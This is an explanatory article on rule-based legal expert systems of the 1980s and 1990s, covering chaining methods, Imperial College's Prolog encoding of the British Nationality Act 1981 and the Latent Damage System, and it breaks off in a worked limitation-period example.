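# Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s: why rule-based adjudication failed on vague standards, uncertainty and changing facts

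## What were legal expert systems?

A legal expert system is a computer program that applies encoded legal knowledge to the facts of a case and gives an answer with reasons. Researchers built most of these programs in the 1980s and 1990s, usually by writing out the law as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this legal result follows". A user, typically a lawyer or an official, answered questions about the case, and the program reported a result and the rules behind it. The method came from a wider effort in artificial intelligence to put specialists' knowledge of medicine, chemistry or mineral exploration into software.

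The legal programs worked well on law that depends on dates, amounts and status, but badly where the law used words such as "reasonable", where the evidence was doubtful, or where later facts contradicted a conclusion already drawn. People who took part disagree about the overall record. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010), one of the field's few early critics, calls the whole enterprise a failure. Three of the field's researchers, Rissland, Ashley and Loui, report in *AI and Law* that by the mid-1990s government agencies, especially in the Netherlands and Australia, were using systems built with these techniques.

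### The parts of the program

An expert system has two main parts. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes them as a store of facts and rules, and an inference engine that applies the rules to the known facts to deduce new ones. In a legal program, the if-then rules are called the rule base. Leith recalls that research funders in the 1980s thought there were two simple ways to fill it, either by translating legislation into a formal language or by taking some experts away for a few days and having them lay out the rules.

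The inference engine is a general procedure that contains no law, so the same engine can run a rule base on tax or one on nationality. It checks which rules have their conditions met and, as ADTmag's *Rule-based systems have roots in AI* (2001) explains, sets their order when several qualify at once. One further component prompts the user for missing facts, and another explains the answer by listing the rules that produced it.

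A small example shows the parts at work. Allen and Engholm (1978), in *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*, discuss a clause in an insurance policy that lays down when a lapsed policy comes back into force after the customer pays a late premium. The company may simply accept the money. Or it may ask for an application and issue a conditional receipt, meaning a receipt that takes full effect only if the application succeeds. Leaving aside the case in which the company expressly approves the application, the clause comes down to three rules:

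- **Rule 1.** If the customer missed the payment deadline, and the company later accepted the premium without asking for an application, then the policy is back in force.
- **Rule 2.** If the customer missed the payment deadline, and the company asked for an application and issued a conditional receipt, and the application counts as approved, then the policy is back in force.
- **Rule 3.** If the 45th day after the date of the receipt has arrived, and the company had sent no written disapproval before then, then the application counts as approved.

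Suppose a customer missed the deadline and then sent a cheque. The company asked for an application, issued a conditional receipt dated 1 April and has written nothing since. It is now 1 June.

Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. On the first pass, Rule 1 fails because the company did ask for an application. Rule 2 cannot be applied yet because no fact shows that the application counts as approved. Rule 3 succeeds because 61 days have passed without a written disapproval, so the engine adds "the application counts as approved" to its facts. On the second pass, all of Rule 2's conditions are met, and the engine adds "the policy is back in force". A third pass adds nothing, so the engine stops.

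Backward chaining instead starts from the conclusion to be proved and looks for rules and facts that would establish it. A programming textbook from the software company Amzi describes this as breaking a goal into "smaller sub-goals which are easier to prove". Here the goal is "the policy is back in force", which is the conclusion of both Rule 1 and Rule 2. The engine tries Rule 1 first and asks whether the customer missed the deadline. The user answers yes. It then asks whether the company accepted the premium without an application. The user answers no, so the engine drops Rule 1 and tries Rule 2. It already has the answer about the deadline, so it asks only about the application and the conditional receipt, and the user confirms both. The last condition of Rule 2, "the application counts as approved", can be established by another rule, so the engine makes it the new goal. It finds Rule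 3 and asks for the date of the receipt and whether any written disapproval arrived. The answers satisfy Rule 3, which establishes the last condition of Rule 2 and so proves the original goal.

Both methods give the same answer here because they use the same rules and facts. Forward chaining suits a complete file when the user wants everything that follows from it. Backward chaining suits an interview because the program prompts the user only for facts that bear on the goal. Allen and Engholm ask their readers whether, under this clause, the policy is back in force if a customer posted a late cheque two months ago, the company normally requires an application, and it has sent no disapproval. Nobody can tell, because they don't say whether or when the company issued a conditional receipt. A person reading the original clause, which is one dense paragraph, can easily miss this gap, but a backward-chaining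 program would prompt the user for the missing information when it reached Rule 2.

The engine can explain its conclusions with little extra work because it can keep a record of each step. If the user asks why the program needs the date of the receipt, it can display Rule 3 and the goal that Rule 3 serves. At the end it can print the chain from facts to result. But the chain gives no reason to think that Rule 3 is a correct interpretation of the clause. Leith argues that research into lawyers' work shows little need for a program that "simply lists rules and indicates the ordering in which they were triggered". That complaint seems stronger for a barrister preparing an argument than for a clerk checking a claim, who may need to know only which condition the claimant failed to meet.

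### Rule bases and decision trees

People often describe these programs as decision trees, which are fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the result. The insurance clause fits that form easily enough. Did the customer miss the deadline? If so, did the company accept the money without an application? If not, did it issue a conditional receipt? Has the 45th day arrived? Was there a written disapproval before then? Whoever writes the tree has to choose the order of the questions and write out every branch.

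Whoever wrote the three rules did neither. The engine worked out the order of questions in the interview above from the goal and the answers so far. If the goal is instead to find out whether the application counts as approved, the engine goes straight to Rule 3 and asks for two facts. The tree begins with the missed deadline, so its author would have to add a second entrance or draw a second tree. The two also differ when the law changes. The real clause shortens the waiting period to 30 days in New Mexico. The rule base needs one more rule for this, with "30th" in place of "45th" and a condition about the state, and the other three stay as they are. In the tree, the author must find the right place for a question about New Mexico and build a new branch below it. This is easy with five questions but hard in a long statute where dozens of provisions rely on the same concept, because the tree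 has to repeat the relevant questions at each of them.

The distinction can be hard for users to see. If a system has one goal and a few rules, and its engine tries them in the order they were written, two users who give the same answers will get the same questions in the same order, and the consultation could be drawn as a flow chart. Leith calls a yes/no questionnaire on a British health advice site only "a distant relative" of an expert system, but he also says that most legal systems promoted as working products were little different from a list of boxes to tick. These remarks may both be right, since the first concerns how the programs were meant to work and the second what users got. Current usage also blurs the distinction. LawNext's *Expert Systems and Decision Automation Tech Center*, a trade directory, classes question-and-answer chatbots as one form of expert system, although it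 describes the legal kind as a more sophisticated application with a rule base or knowledge base and an inference engine.

Some statutes are well suited to a chart, and the best-known attempt to draw one concerns section 354 of the US Internal Revenue Code. This section sets out when the tax authorities ignore investors' gains or losses from exchanging stock or securities in a corporate reorganization. It contains a general rule, a limitation, an exception with its own conditions, and a special provision for railroads that overrides much of the rest. Allen and Engholm broke the section into one result and eight conditions, which they drew as a line that forks and rejoins. The result applies if a reader can trace an unbroken path to it through conditions that the case satisfies. There are three possible paths, and the shortest, for certain railroad reorganizations, has only three conditions.

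Over nine years Allen gave law students at the University of Michigan problems on several sections of the tax code. Those who used versions redrafted in this way answered about 20 percent faster and about 30 percent more accurately than those who used the original text. The problems tested only whether students could connect the parts of a provision logically. Allen excluded questions that called for analogy or for judgement about what a word meant, so the gain applies only to the structure of a statute. The chart is closer to a picture of a rule base than to a decision tree, because it shows which combinations of conditions are enough but leaves open the order in which to ask about them.

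### Where the idea came from

By then, Layman Allen had been working on the structure of legal sentences for two decades, and he had begun without a computer. Allen (1957) wrote *Symbolic Logic* for lawyers who draft contracts, wills and statutes. He thought much litigation arose from ambiguities that drafters created by accident, and he proposed that they write each provision as numbered conditions above a line and the legal result below it, with explicit signs for "and", "not", "if and only if" and the two meanings of "or". He intended this layout for human writers, but a provision written this way is already close to something a machine can process.

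Buchanan and Headrick (1970), in *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, explored how computers might be used in legal reasoning. Bruce Buchanan was a computer scientist at Stanford who had helped write Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. Thomas Headrick had trained as a lawyer. They wrote that a legal rule is conceptually an if-then statement, in which certain facts lead to certain legal consequences. They imagined a program that would take the facts of a case and the result a lawyer wanted, and search for a chain of rules leading from the facts to that result.

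They cautioned that in practice the applicable rule "rarely emerges so neatly". Two rules may fit the same events and lead to opposite results. Most programs of the day handled such conflicts by applying whichever rule came first or ranked as strongest, an approach they described as a simple trick. Lawyers also argue by analogy from earlier cases, and computer science offered little help with this beyond a program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Later builders of legal expert systems ran into both problems.

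L. Thorne McCarty's *Reflections on "Taxman"* (1977) described one of the first working attempts at a legal expert system, his corporate tax program TAXMAN. Rissland and colleagues characterize its method as theorem proving, in which the program tried to derive the tax treatment of a transaction from a description of events such as a corporation issuing securities, transferring property or distributing dividends. The rules classified those events, for example as taxable or not.

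Most builders of legal systems, however, had a medical model in mind. MYCIN, another Stanford program, advised doctors on which antimicrobial drug to give. McCarty (1980), in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant*, explains why medicine was the easier case. MYCIN could represent a patient as a list of symptoms and test results, each present or absent, and its rules linked those features to diseases with a measure of probability. The facts of a lawsuit are harder to represent because they involve what people did, believed and intended, as well as houses, cars, businesses and courts. Leith accepts that MYCIN gave useful advice in the laboratory within its very small area, but points out that it went unused once it moved to the hospital wards.

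McCarty wrote in 1980 that AI researchers had only recently begun to take the idea of a legal expert system seriously. The field then developed quickly, according to a chronology by Rissland and colleagues. By 1981, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had built a system for settling product liability claims. At Imperial College London, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others turned part of the British Nationality Act into a program. In 1987, Carole Hafner and Don Berman organized the first International Conference on AI and Law at Northeastern University in the United States. The field had an international association by 1991 and a journal a year later.

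### Adviser, official's assistant or judge

A program that works out legal results could do at least three jobs. It could advise a lawyer, who could ignore it. It could help an official who must decide many claims under the same rules. Or it could decide a dispute between two parties who each claim the law supports them. The rules and the engine might be identical in all three, but the jobs differ in who is responsible for the result and how much harm a wrong answer does before somebody notices it.

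Builders mostly claimed that their systems did the first job, and sometimes the second. Buchanan and Headrick observed that a lawyer wants an argument that a client is not liable, and rarely wants to be told whether the client is. They imagined a program that would help construct such an argument. McCarty likewise described the typical system as a dialogue in which a lawyer states the facts and the computer suggests an analysis or a course of action. He also thought that some decisions about people's rights might one day be made entirely within a computer system, much as computerized land registers already managed property transactions. He thought European lawyers took that prospect more seriously than Americans did.

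The clearest British example of an expert system for the bench was CASE, which David Bainbridge designed to help magistrates with sentencing. It was meant to handle the rules and retrieve the relevant statutes and appeal cases, so that the magistrate could concentrate on discretionary matters such as the aims of the sentence. According to Leith, it never got beyond the demonstration stage.

The idea of computers as judges was largely speculative. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) was a law professor's thought experiment for testing theories about how judges decide. People who built systems avoided the idea. In a 1984 message to an electronic digest for AI researchers, headed *judicial expert systems* (1984), the TAXMAN project told an enquirer that TAXMAN was not, strictly speaking, a judicial expert system, since the project was exploring theoretical questions and was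 not yet trying to build a large practical system even for lawyers. James Popple, who built a legal program called SHYSTER, considered "judgment machines" in *Legal Expert Systems* and concluded that researchers would do better to work on expert systems. Smith, who founded an AI research project at the University of British Columbia's law faculty, thought that the ideal of a rule of law, as opposed to a rule of persons, "seduces us" into picturing computers as judges. Even Leith, who gives the most ambitious account of the field's aims, accuses it of trying to turn lawyers, rather than judges, into robots.

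Most of these programs were meant to advise, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to replace a court. But legal advice still involves predicting what a court would decide. Telling a customer that a lapsed insurance policy is back in force means predicting what a judge would hold if the company refused to pay. Advising differs little from adjudicating when that prediction is easy, but when it is hard, even an advisory program needs some model of how courts decide doubtful points.

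### Bright-line rules and standards

How easy the prediction is depends a good deal on how the law states its conditions. A bright-line rule has conditions that can be checked with little judgement, such as an age or a deadline, while a standard is a test that needs judgement in each case. The insurance clause is a bright-line rule in contract law. It gives the company until the 45th day after the date of the receipt to send its disapproval, and anyone can check that date on a calendar. An example of a standard comes from the *Restatement of Contracts*, an American summary of contract law, which Allen used as an illustration in 1957. If one party breaks a promise, the other party's duty to perform ends when the breach is "so material as to justify" a refusal to perform.

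Allen had no trouble putting the second provision into if-then form: if the breach is so material as to justify refusal, then it discharges the duty. With one condition and one result, this rule is logically simpler than the insurance clause. But the parties' entire dispute is over whether that one condition is met. A program with this rule can only prompt its user to enter whether the breach was that serious, which is probably what the user hoped to learn. Whoever wrote the rules might add another, perhaps that a breach is serious enough if it deprives the other side of most of what it bargained for, but the user would then have to judge what counts as "most of what it bargained for". Legal theorists call this problem open texture, meaning that the definition of a term does not settle how it applies to cases that nobody foresaw.

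The contrast is one of degree. Even the insurance clause requires that the company "notified the insured in writing", and someone may have to decide whether a letter lost in the post counts. But most cases raise no such question, so a program can usually apply the clause.

Allen had spent his career attacking poor drafting, yet he and Engholm treat vague standards as usually deliberate. They distinguish vagueness in a provision's main terms, which drafters use to cover circumstances they cannot foresee, from ambiguity in its connecting words, which is usually an oversight. *Logic and Laws*, an article on the same theme, adds that terms such as "undue", "sufficient" and "good faith" allow a tribunal to soften a rule that would otherwise be harsh. A programmer who replaces a standard with a fixed number therefore changes the law. Buchanan and Headrick had already warned in 1970 that adapting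 law to the computer might lead to demands to rid it of ambiguity altogether.

Another option was to choose the field of law carefully. McCarty noticed that corporate tax, which most lawyers find forbidding, suited a program much better than the first-year subjects that seemed the obvious place to start, such as assault and simple contracts. Students find those subjects easy because they draw on ordinary experience of how people get hurt and what people mean when they strike a bargain, and a program has no such experience. Corporate tax deals with securities, dividends and mergers, which the law itself created, and commercial pressure had kept the rules about them fairly precise. McCarty concluded that an expert system for that field was feasible. He was also trying to model how judges reshape a concept such as "taxable income" during a contested case, which he thought was possible for corporate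 tax. In many other areas of law he considered it impossible, because the facts that a program would have to represent were overwhelmingly complex.

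## How was a statute turned into a program?

Nationality law has much in common with the corporate tax law that McCarty favoured. Citizenship exists only because the law created it, and whether somebody has it depends mostly on dates, places and family relationships. In the summer of 1983, computer scientists at Imperial College London set out to write the British Nationality Act 1981 as a program. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose this statute partly because it was controversial. It had introduced several new classes of citizenship, and they hoped that spelling out the definitions might help clarify the dispute. The Act was also relatively self-contained, and because it had come into force only on 1 January 1983, there was no case law on it yet. With an older statute, rules taken from the text alone would have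 missed how the courts had since interpreted it.

The team wanted only to find out whether Prolog, a programming language based on logic, could express legislation and apply it mechanically to individual cases. They stressed that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, which they thought a much harder problem, and they never meant to develop the program into a finished product. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, classes the program as a proof of concept. The team dealt with vague phrases such as "good character" by assuming they applied and attaching them to the answer as conditions.

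The Act has 73 pages, divided into five parts and nine schedules. Each of the first four parts defines one kind of citizenship or status, and the fifth part and the schedules contain definitions that the others rely on. A person can become a British citizen by six routes: birth, adoption, descent, registration, naturalization, or holding the right status on the day the Act came into force. The table of contents lists these topics but shows little of how the provisions depend on one another. The team therefore drew diagrams with the legal result at the top and the alternative or joint requirements branching out below.

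### From a sentence to a Horn clause

A Prolog program consists of Horn clauses, which are rules with exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, such as "A if B and C". A clause with no conditions is a fact, such as "William is the father of Peter". A list of conditions with no conclusion is a query. Prolog answers queries by backward chaining, trying rules and their conditions in the order the programmer wrote them.

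Horn clauses attracted the team because each one could serve as both a statement of law and an instruction to the machine. In most programming languages, the effect of a line depends on what earlier lines have done to the computer's memory, so a reader can't check it in isolation. But a reader can compare a Horn clause directly with the section of the statute it comes from. The team thought the resemblance between the clauses and the statute would give people more confidence in the program and make it easier to update when the law changed.

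They began at the beginning. Section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* concerns anyone "born in the United Kingdom after commencement", where commencement is the day the Act came into force, and that day itself counts. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is either (a) a British citizen or (b) "settled in the United Kingdom". As a first attempt, the team turned paragraph (a) into a rule like this:

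```
X is a British citizen
   if X was born in the UK
   and X's date of birth was D
   and D is on or after commencement
   and P is a parent of X
   and P was a British citizen on D
```

X, P and D are variables, so the rule covers any child, any parent and any date. "Parent" needs two small rules, one for mothers and one for fathers, because the program contains no everyday knowledge about families. Paragraph (b) needs another version of the main rule with a different last line. The team avoided writing out the first three conditions twice by defining an intermediate concept, having a parent who qualifies on date D, with one rule for parents who are citizens and another for parents who are settled. Each "or" in the English sentence becomes a choice between rules, which Prolog tries in turn.

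Section 50 defines "settled", but the team worked from the top down and did not have to encode that definition first. If the program needed a condition for which it had no rules, it asked the user, so the team could try out section 1 before adding section 50. The team never wrote rules for some conditions. The right to live in the UK under the Immigration Act 1971, for instance, depends on an earlier statute, and the team left it to a human expert or to some future program for that Act.

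### Why the first version had to be rewritten

The first rule had to be revised to handle section 1(3), which gives some children born in the UK a right to register as citizens if, while they are minors, a parent becomes a citizen or becomes settled and somebody applies for them. This subsection covers only a child who is not already a citizen "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". The first rule could establish that a child was a citizen, but it did not record which subsection made the child one. It also attached no date to the child's citizenship, and the program could not apply the word "becomes" without comparing dates.

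The team solved both problems by changing the conclusion and splitting the rule in two. The first half deals with acquiring citizenship, and the second with still having it later:

```
X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
   if X was born in the UK
   and X's date of birth was D
   and D is on or after commencement
   and X has a parent who qualifies on D

X is a British citizen on date D under section S
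   if X is alive on D
   and X acquired British citizenship on date E under section S
   and D is on or after E
   and X did not cease to be a citizen between E and D
```

A person can cease to be a citizen by renouncing citizenship or being deprived of it, and the condition that the person be alive ends citizenship at death. Writing these rules also revealed that section 1(1) of the Act does not specify when citizenship begins. The team assumed that it begins at birth. For abandoned newborns, who are covered by section 1(2), they used the date the baby was found, since the date of birth may be unknown.

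Later sections caused more trouble. If a man dies before his child is born, he cannot be a British citizen at the time of the birth, because the new rules end his citizenship at death. Section 48 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* instead uses the parent's status when the parent died, and the team only had to add a few rules for such children. They also had to make a small adjustment for section 50(9), which treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all of hers.

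Section 47 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* was much harder to turn into rules. As the Act originally stood, a child whose parents married after the birth could become legitimate "as from the date of the marriage". If a boy was born in 1984 and his parents married in 1986, the man could count as his father under the Act in 1987 but not in 1985. The team therefore had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on date D" in every rule that mentioned a parent. Whether the marriage had this effect also depended on the law of the place where the father was domiciled at the time, which could be foreign law.

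Sergot and colleagues admit that this sort of trial and error would be bad practice in ordinary programming. They defend it by arguing that programmers can normally check a program against its specification, but here the rules were the specification. They compare the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which mathematicians also develop by trial and revision. Changes became harder as the number of rules grew, and once there were hundreds, even a minor one could be difficult. The ease of a change was "largely a matter of luck", and usually depended on whether somebody had chosen a convenient concept at the start.

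Later amendments to the Act suggest how easily the program could have been updated. Section 1 of the *British Nationality Act 1981*, as it stood in September 2026, also makes a child born in the UK a citizen if a parent is a member of the armed forces, which would take little more than an extra rule. But section 1(1) now also covers births in certain overseas territories, where a child qualifies if a parent is settled in either the UK or the territory of birth. The team's concept of a qualifying parent includes a date but not a territory, so someone would have to add the territory and then revise the rules that use the concept.

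The law on fathers has changed too. The *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* replaced section 50(9) with a definition under which the mother's husband at the time of the birth is the father. If there is no such husband, the father may be a man treated as the father under fertility treatment legislation, or a man who proves paternity in a prescribed way. Section 47 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* ceased to have effect in 2006. These are large changes in the law, but most of the changes to the program would be in the rules that define "father", and the rules that only use the word could stay the same. So the team's claim about easy maintenance seems right for some amendments and wrong for others, and it would have been hard to predict in 1983 which amendments would be easy to make.

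### A consultation about Peter

The team ran the rules through APES, a program that added questions and explanations to Prolog. In their published example, the query is whether an invented boy called Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under any section of the Act.

Prolog starts with the rule about being a citizen on a given date. The first condition is that Peter is alive on that date, so the program asks the user when he was born (3 May 1983) and whether he died before 16 January 1984 (no). The next condition is that he acquired citizenship under some section, and Prolog tries the rule for section 1(1) first. The program asks whether Peter was born in the UK, and the user answers yes. The program already has his date of birth and can work out that it falls after commencement. That leaves the condition about a qualifying parent, so the program asks who Peter's father is.

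Instead of answering, the user types "why", and APES responds with the chain of rules that led to the question. If someone is Peter's father, he is Peter's parent. If that parent was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter has a qualifying parent. The other conditions are met, so if Peter has a qualifying parent, he acquired citizenship on that day under section 1(1). If he has not lost it since, he is a citizen on the date in the query.

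The user now answers "William", and the program has a new goal, to show that William was a British citizen on the day Peter was born. It returns to the rule it started with and applies it to William, who was born in the UK on 1 March 1952 and was still alive when Peter was born. Section 1(1) does not apply to William, because he was born long before the Act came into force. The program next asks whether he was found abandoned as a newborn baby, and then whether he was adopted. The user answers no to both. The program then reaches the rules for people who became citizens on the day the Act came into force. It asks whether William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, the main status under the old law, on 31 December 1982, and whether he had the right to live in the UK on that date. The user answers yes to both, so the program concludes that William was a British citizen from 1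 January 1983.

After resolving the questions about the father, the program asks whether Peter has ever renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it. He has not, and APES confirms that he is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it shows the rule it used and the four conditions it established. Typing "how 2" shows the rule used to establish the second condition, that Peter acquired citizenship at birth.

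No official would ask some of these questions. William was thirty when the Act came into force, so he could not have been found as a newborn baby after that date, and the adoption route is open only to minors. His answers could not have mattered. The program asked because the rules for those routes came earlier in the list, and because it asked about the abandonment or the adoption before comparing any dates. Sergot and colleagues note that the quality of the dialogue depends on the order of the rules and conditions, and that they spent little effort on improving it.

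To make the example dialogue easier to follow, the team also omitted the rules about posthumous and illegitimate children. As a result, the dialogue doesn't cover whether William was married to Peter's mother, which an official would have had to ask. As the law stood in 1984, if they had not married, William would not have been Peter's father under the Act, and Peter's claim would have depended on his mother.

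### Conditions about things that never happened

Some parts of the Act depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Section 14 defines a British citizen "by descent", who generally cannot pass citizenship on to children born abroad. One paragraph in the original text of the *British Nationality Act 1981* covers a woman born abroad who registers as a citizen because of her marriage. She is a citizen by descent if her husband became one when the Act came into force, or "would have done so but for his having died" or renounced his earlier citizenship. Section 14 contains similar wording in several other places, including one that depends on how the old law would have treated a woman "if male".

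Philosophers and logicians call such statements counterfactual conditionals, and they are notoriously hard to analyse. If a man who died in 1980 had lived until 1983, he might have emigrated, renounced his citizenship or divorced. A program would seem to need a way to decide which of these possibilities to rule out. Sergot and colleagues argued that the drafters used the phrase as a shortcut, to reuse a complicated list of conditions from elsewhere in the Act with one change, and did not intend anyone to consider what else might have happened.

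So the team wrote one set of rules for people who were alive at commencement and another for people who had died earlier but had met all the other conditions before they died. The ordinary rule could not cover the man who died in 1980, because it requires him to have been a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies immediately before the Act came into force. The extra rule instead uses the status he held during his life. The team found this work "extremely tedious". They had to trace every provision that the phrase implicitly relied on and add many rules. They pointed out that the drafter had been trying to avoid this same work.

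They considered a quicker method: delete the fact of the man's death from the program's memory, run the ordinary rules, and then restore the fact. Prolog can do this, but the result would depend on earlier changes to the program's memory, and the team would have lost the property that made Horn clauses attractive. A third possibility was to write rules about what could be proved from an altered set of facts. This was logically sound but needed an extension of Prolog. They thought the harder problem was an earlier one, working out what the drafter had meant.

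Official discretion was easier to represent than it looked. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to extend a twelve-month time limit to six years. The team wrote one rule with the normal limit and another with the longer one, which applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should. These rules are good enough for working out whether somebody is a citizen, but they would not help an official decide whether the circumstances are special.

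Prohibitions raised a different problem, because the conclusion of a Horn clause cannot be negative. Kowalski returned to the Act in 1989 to deal with them in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. Section 40 sets out two situations in which the Secretary of State may deprive a person of citizenship. It then forbids him to do so unless he is satisfied that it would not be "conducive to the public good" for the person to remain a citizen. If the program contained the permissions and the prohibition as separate rules, it might derive both that he may act and that he may not in the same case. Kowalski dropped the separate prohibition and added its test to each permission. The program then gives the right result, but its rules no longer match the section as printed, and Kowalski grants that the original wording is more natural.

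This method did not work for every provision. Under section 44, the Secretary of State need not give reasons for certain decisions, and nothing in the section affects the jurisdiction of the courts. Neither point is a condition or conclusion of any rule about who is a citizen, so Kowalski had no rule to attach them to.

### Testing, scale and drafting

A student, Fariba Sadri, translated the statute into a program in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the 73 pages, leaving out mainly the amendments to other statutes, the criminal offences and some decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. This speed would have been unusual in medicine or geology, where builders of expert systems complained that putting experts' knowledge into rules by hand was slow and costly, a problem they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Sergot and colleagues thought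 legislation almost free of this problem because the law is already written down. Leith attacked the project over whose reading of the law it contained.

The complete translation came to about 500 rules. By December 1983 the team had about 150 of them, dealing with how people acquire British citizenship, running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They estimated that the whole Act would need 512 kilobytes. Larger machines were available by the time they published in 1986, but they had gone on to other legislation instead of moving the program to one.

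They tested the program only on a limited number of real and imaginary people, mainly to see whether it classed them as citizens, and were somewhat surprised that it ran at an acceptable speed. They give no error rate and don't compare its answers with decisions by officials or courts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a student could write most of a modern statute as rules that a small computer could run, but much weaker evidence that the rules were right. As COHUBICOL points out, a user would still have to check the answers against a court's understanding of the text.

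*Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, a later paper by members of the group (Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues), explains that the project put coverage first and settled for ad hoc solutions when a provision was hard to represent. Even so, the Act was harder to encode than they had expected, mainly because of its size. They also conceded that it might be "atypically amenable" to the method, since it was fairly short, clearly written and self-contained. For their next project they deliberately chose welfare legislation, which was much longer, had been amended many times and interacted with many other laws. Adam Wyner, in a commentary in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012), calls the nationality work a constrained feasibility study and says it had no method.

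The most ambitious practical claim in the 1986 paper is that writing a bill as rules might help a drafter notice unintended ambiguities, simplify the wording and test the consequences before the bill becomes law. Allen had argued much the same in 1957, and the point came up again in January 1984, when the team demonstrated the program to officials from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, who had helped to draft the Act. Sergot and colleagues thought that many of these benefits would come from writing the rules in logic, even if nobody ran them on a computer.

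Their own experience gives this some support. Writing the rules exposed the missing date on which citizenship begins. But they found fewer cases of imprecision and ambiguity than they had expected, and in most of them the intended meaning was easy to see. Testing consequences was also hard. A drafter would want answers to general questions, such as whether any child born in the UK could be left without a nationality, but Prolog worked best on one person at a time, and the team derived only a limited number of general results. A drafter using such a program would mostly have had to invent people like Peter, and could have missed the awkward cases.

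## Where did rule-based systems work?

The nationality program was only an experiment, but some other projects became products that lawyers could buy, and government offices have used others to decide real claims for decades. An experiment can show that rules can express a piece of law, and a product shows that its seller expected buyers. Finding out whether a system decides real cases correctly requires putting it into daily use and checking its decisions.

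### Six hundred pages of benefit law

The Imperial College group's next project was another, much larger demonstration, covering supplementary benefit, a British payment to people with very low incomes. The legislation ran to about 600 pages. The government funded the work to find out whether AI could help the department that paid the benefit. In the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues, Adam Wyner reports that the team coded 90 percent of the legislation in two months. The team wanted a single rule base that would serve clerks deciding claims, solicitors advising on them and organizations trying to comply with the law. Programs built on it could then work out an entitlement, explain a decision or check that an office had followed the right procedure.

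The team worked quickly partly because they broke the text down as little as possible. Under one rule, claimants need not be available for work if they are regularly and substantially engaged in caring for a severely disabled person. Another rule splits this condition into two parts, whether the care is regular and substantial and whether the person receiving it is severely disabled. If the rules stop there, the program can only repeat the statutory phrases to the user as questions.

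Wyner adds that nobody supervised the coding or evaluated the result. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, explain that the main aim was to study how to represent law in logic, and that a working expert system was never the priority. The project is therefore good evidence that the method could handle a long statute, but it doesn't show whether claimants would have received the right amount.

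Routen and Bench-Capon also give a practical reason to encode the statute itself instead of an expert's summary of it. One British pension went to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and a separate section set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert asked in August 1978 who qualified might well have answered "men over 95 and women over 90". A program containing that answer would have been wrong within a year, because the test depends on date of birth and the survivors kept getting older. If the programmer writes one rule for each section, the program stays correct as time passes.

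### A legal expert system on sale

In 1988 the law publisher Butterworths began selling *Latent Damage Law – The Expert System*, by Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind. An advertisement in the June issue of The Knowledge Engineering Review offered two floppy disks and a hardback book for £64.50 and called the package the first of its kind. The program, usually known as the Latent Damage System, ran on an ordinary IBM personal computer.

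It dealt only with how long a claimant has to start legal proceedings over damage that nobody could see at first, such as cracks in a building's foundations. English law gives people a fixed period in which to sue for negligence, and before 1986 that period could run out before a building's owner knew anything was wrong. The House of Lords called this "harsh and absurd", according to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Always revitalising and evolving*, and Parliament changed the law by adding new rules to the old ones. A *Book Review* in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly* complained that the same facts could now give rise to nine different limitation periods.

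Susskind had written his doctorate on expert systems in law, but the program's legal knowledge came mainly from Capper, a lawyer at the firm Masons who had once been a programmer. Leith describes Capper as well respected for his knowledge of the law. The program therefore drew on a specialist's knowledge, whereas the nationality rules came only from the text of the Act. In its advertisement, the publisher claimed that the program also covered the case law on negligence and could reason with the "informal and judgmental knowledge" of experts.

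Little is known about how much lawyers used the Latent Damage System. Leith counts it among the few legal expert systems that the public could obtain, and says it was aimed at expert users and covered six pages of dense legislation. He gives no figures for sales or users and does not compare its answers with those of lawyers. The system shows that two specialists could finish a program on a narrow, difficult topic and make it good enough for a law publisher to sell, but it is weak evidence that such programs changed legal practice.

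### From three dates to a deadline

The topic was a good choice, because most of the difficulty lies in combining several simple rules. UK Parliament's *Latent Damage Act 1986* gives the claimant the later of two time limits. One runs for six years from the date on which the right to sue arose, which in these cases is normally when the damage occurred. The other runs for three years from the date on which the claimant first knew enough to sue. There is also a final cut-off fifteen years after the last negligent act, even if nobody has noticed the damage by then. In outline:

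```
ordinary deadline = later of (damage + 6 years)
                         and (knowledge + 3 years)

final deadline    = earlier of (ordinary deadline)
                           and (negligent act + 15 years)
```

Suppose an engineer negligently designed the foundations of a house on 1 March 1988. The foundations cracked out of sight on 1 June 1990, and the owner discovered the cracks, their cause and the engineer's identity on 1 September 1997. The six-year limit, counted from the damage, had expired on 1 June 1996. The three-year limit, counted from the discovery, gave the owner until 1 September 2000 to sue, which was before the cut-off on 1 March 2003, counted from the negligent design. If the discovery had come four years later, the three-year limit would have run to September 2004, but the cut-off would have ended the claim in March 2003.

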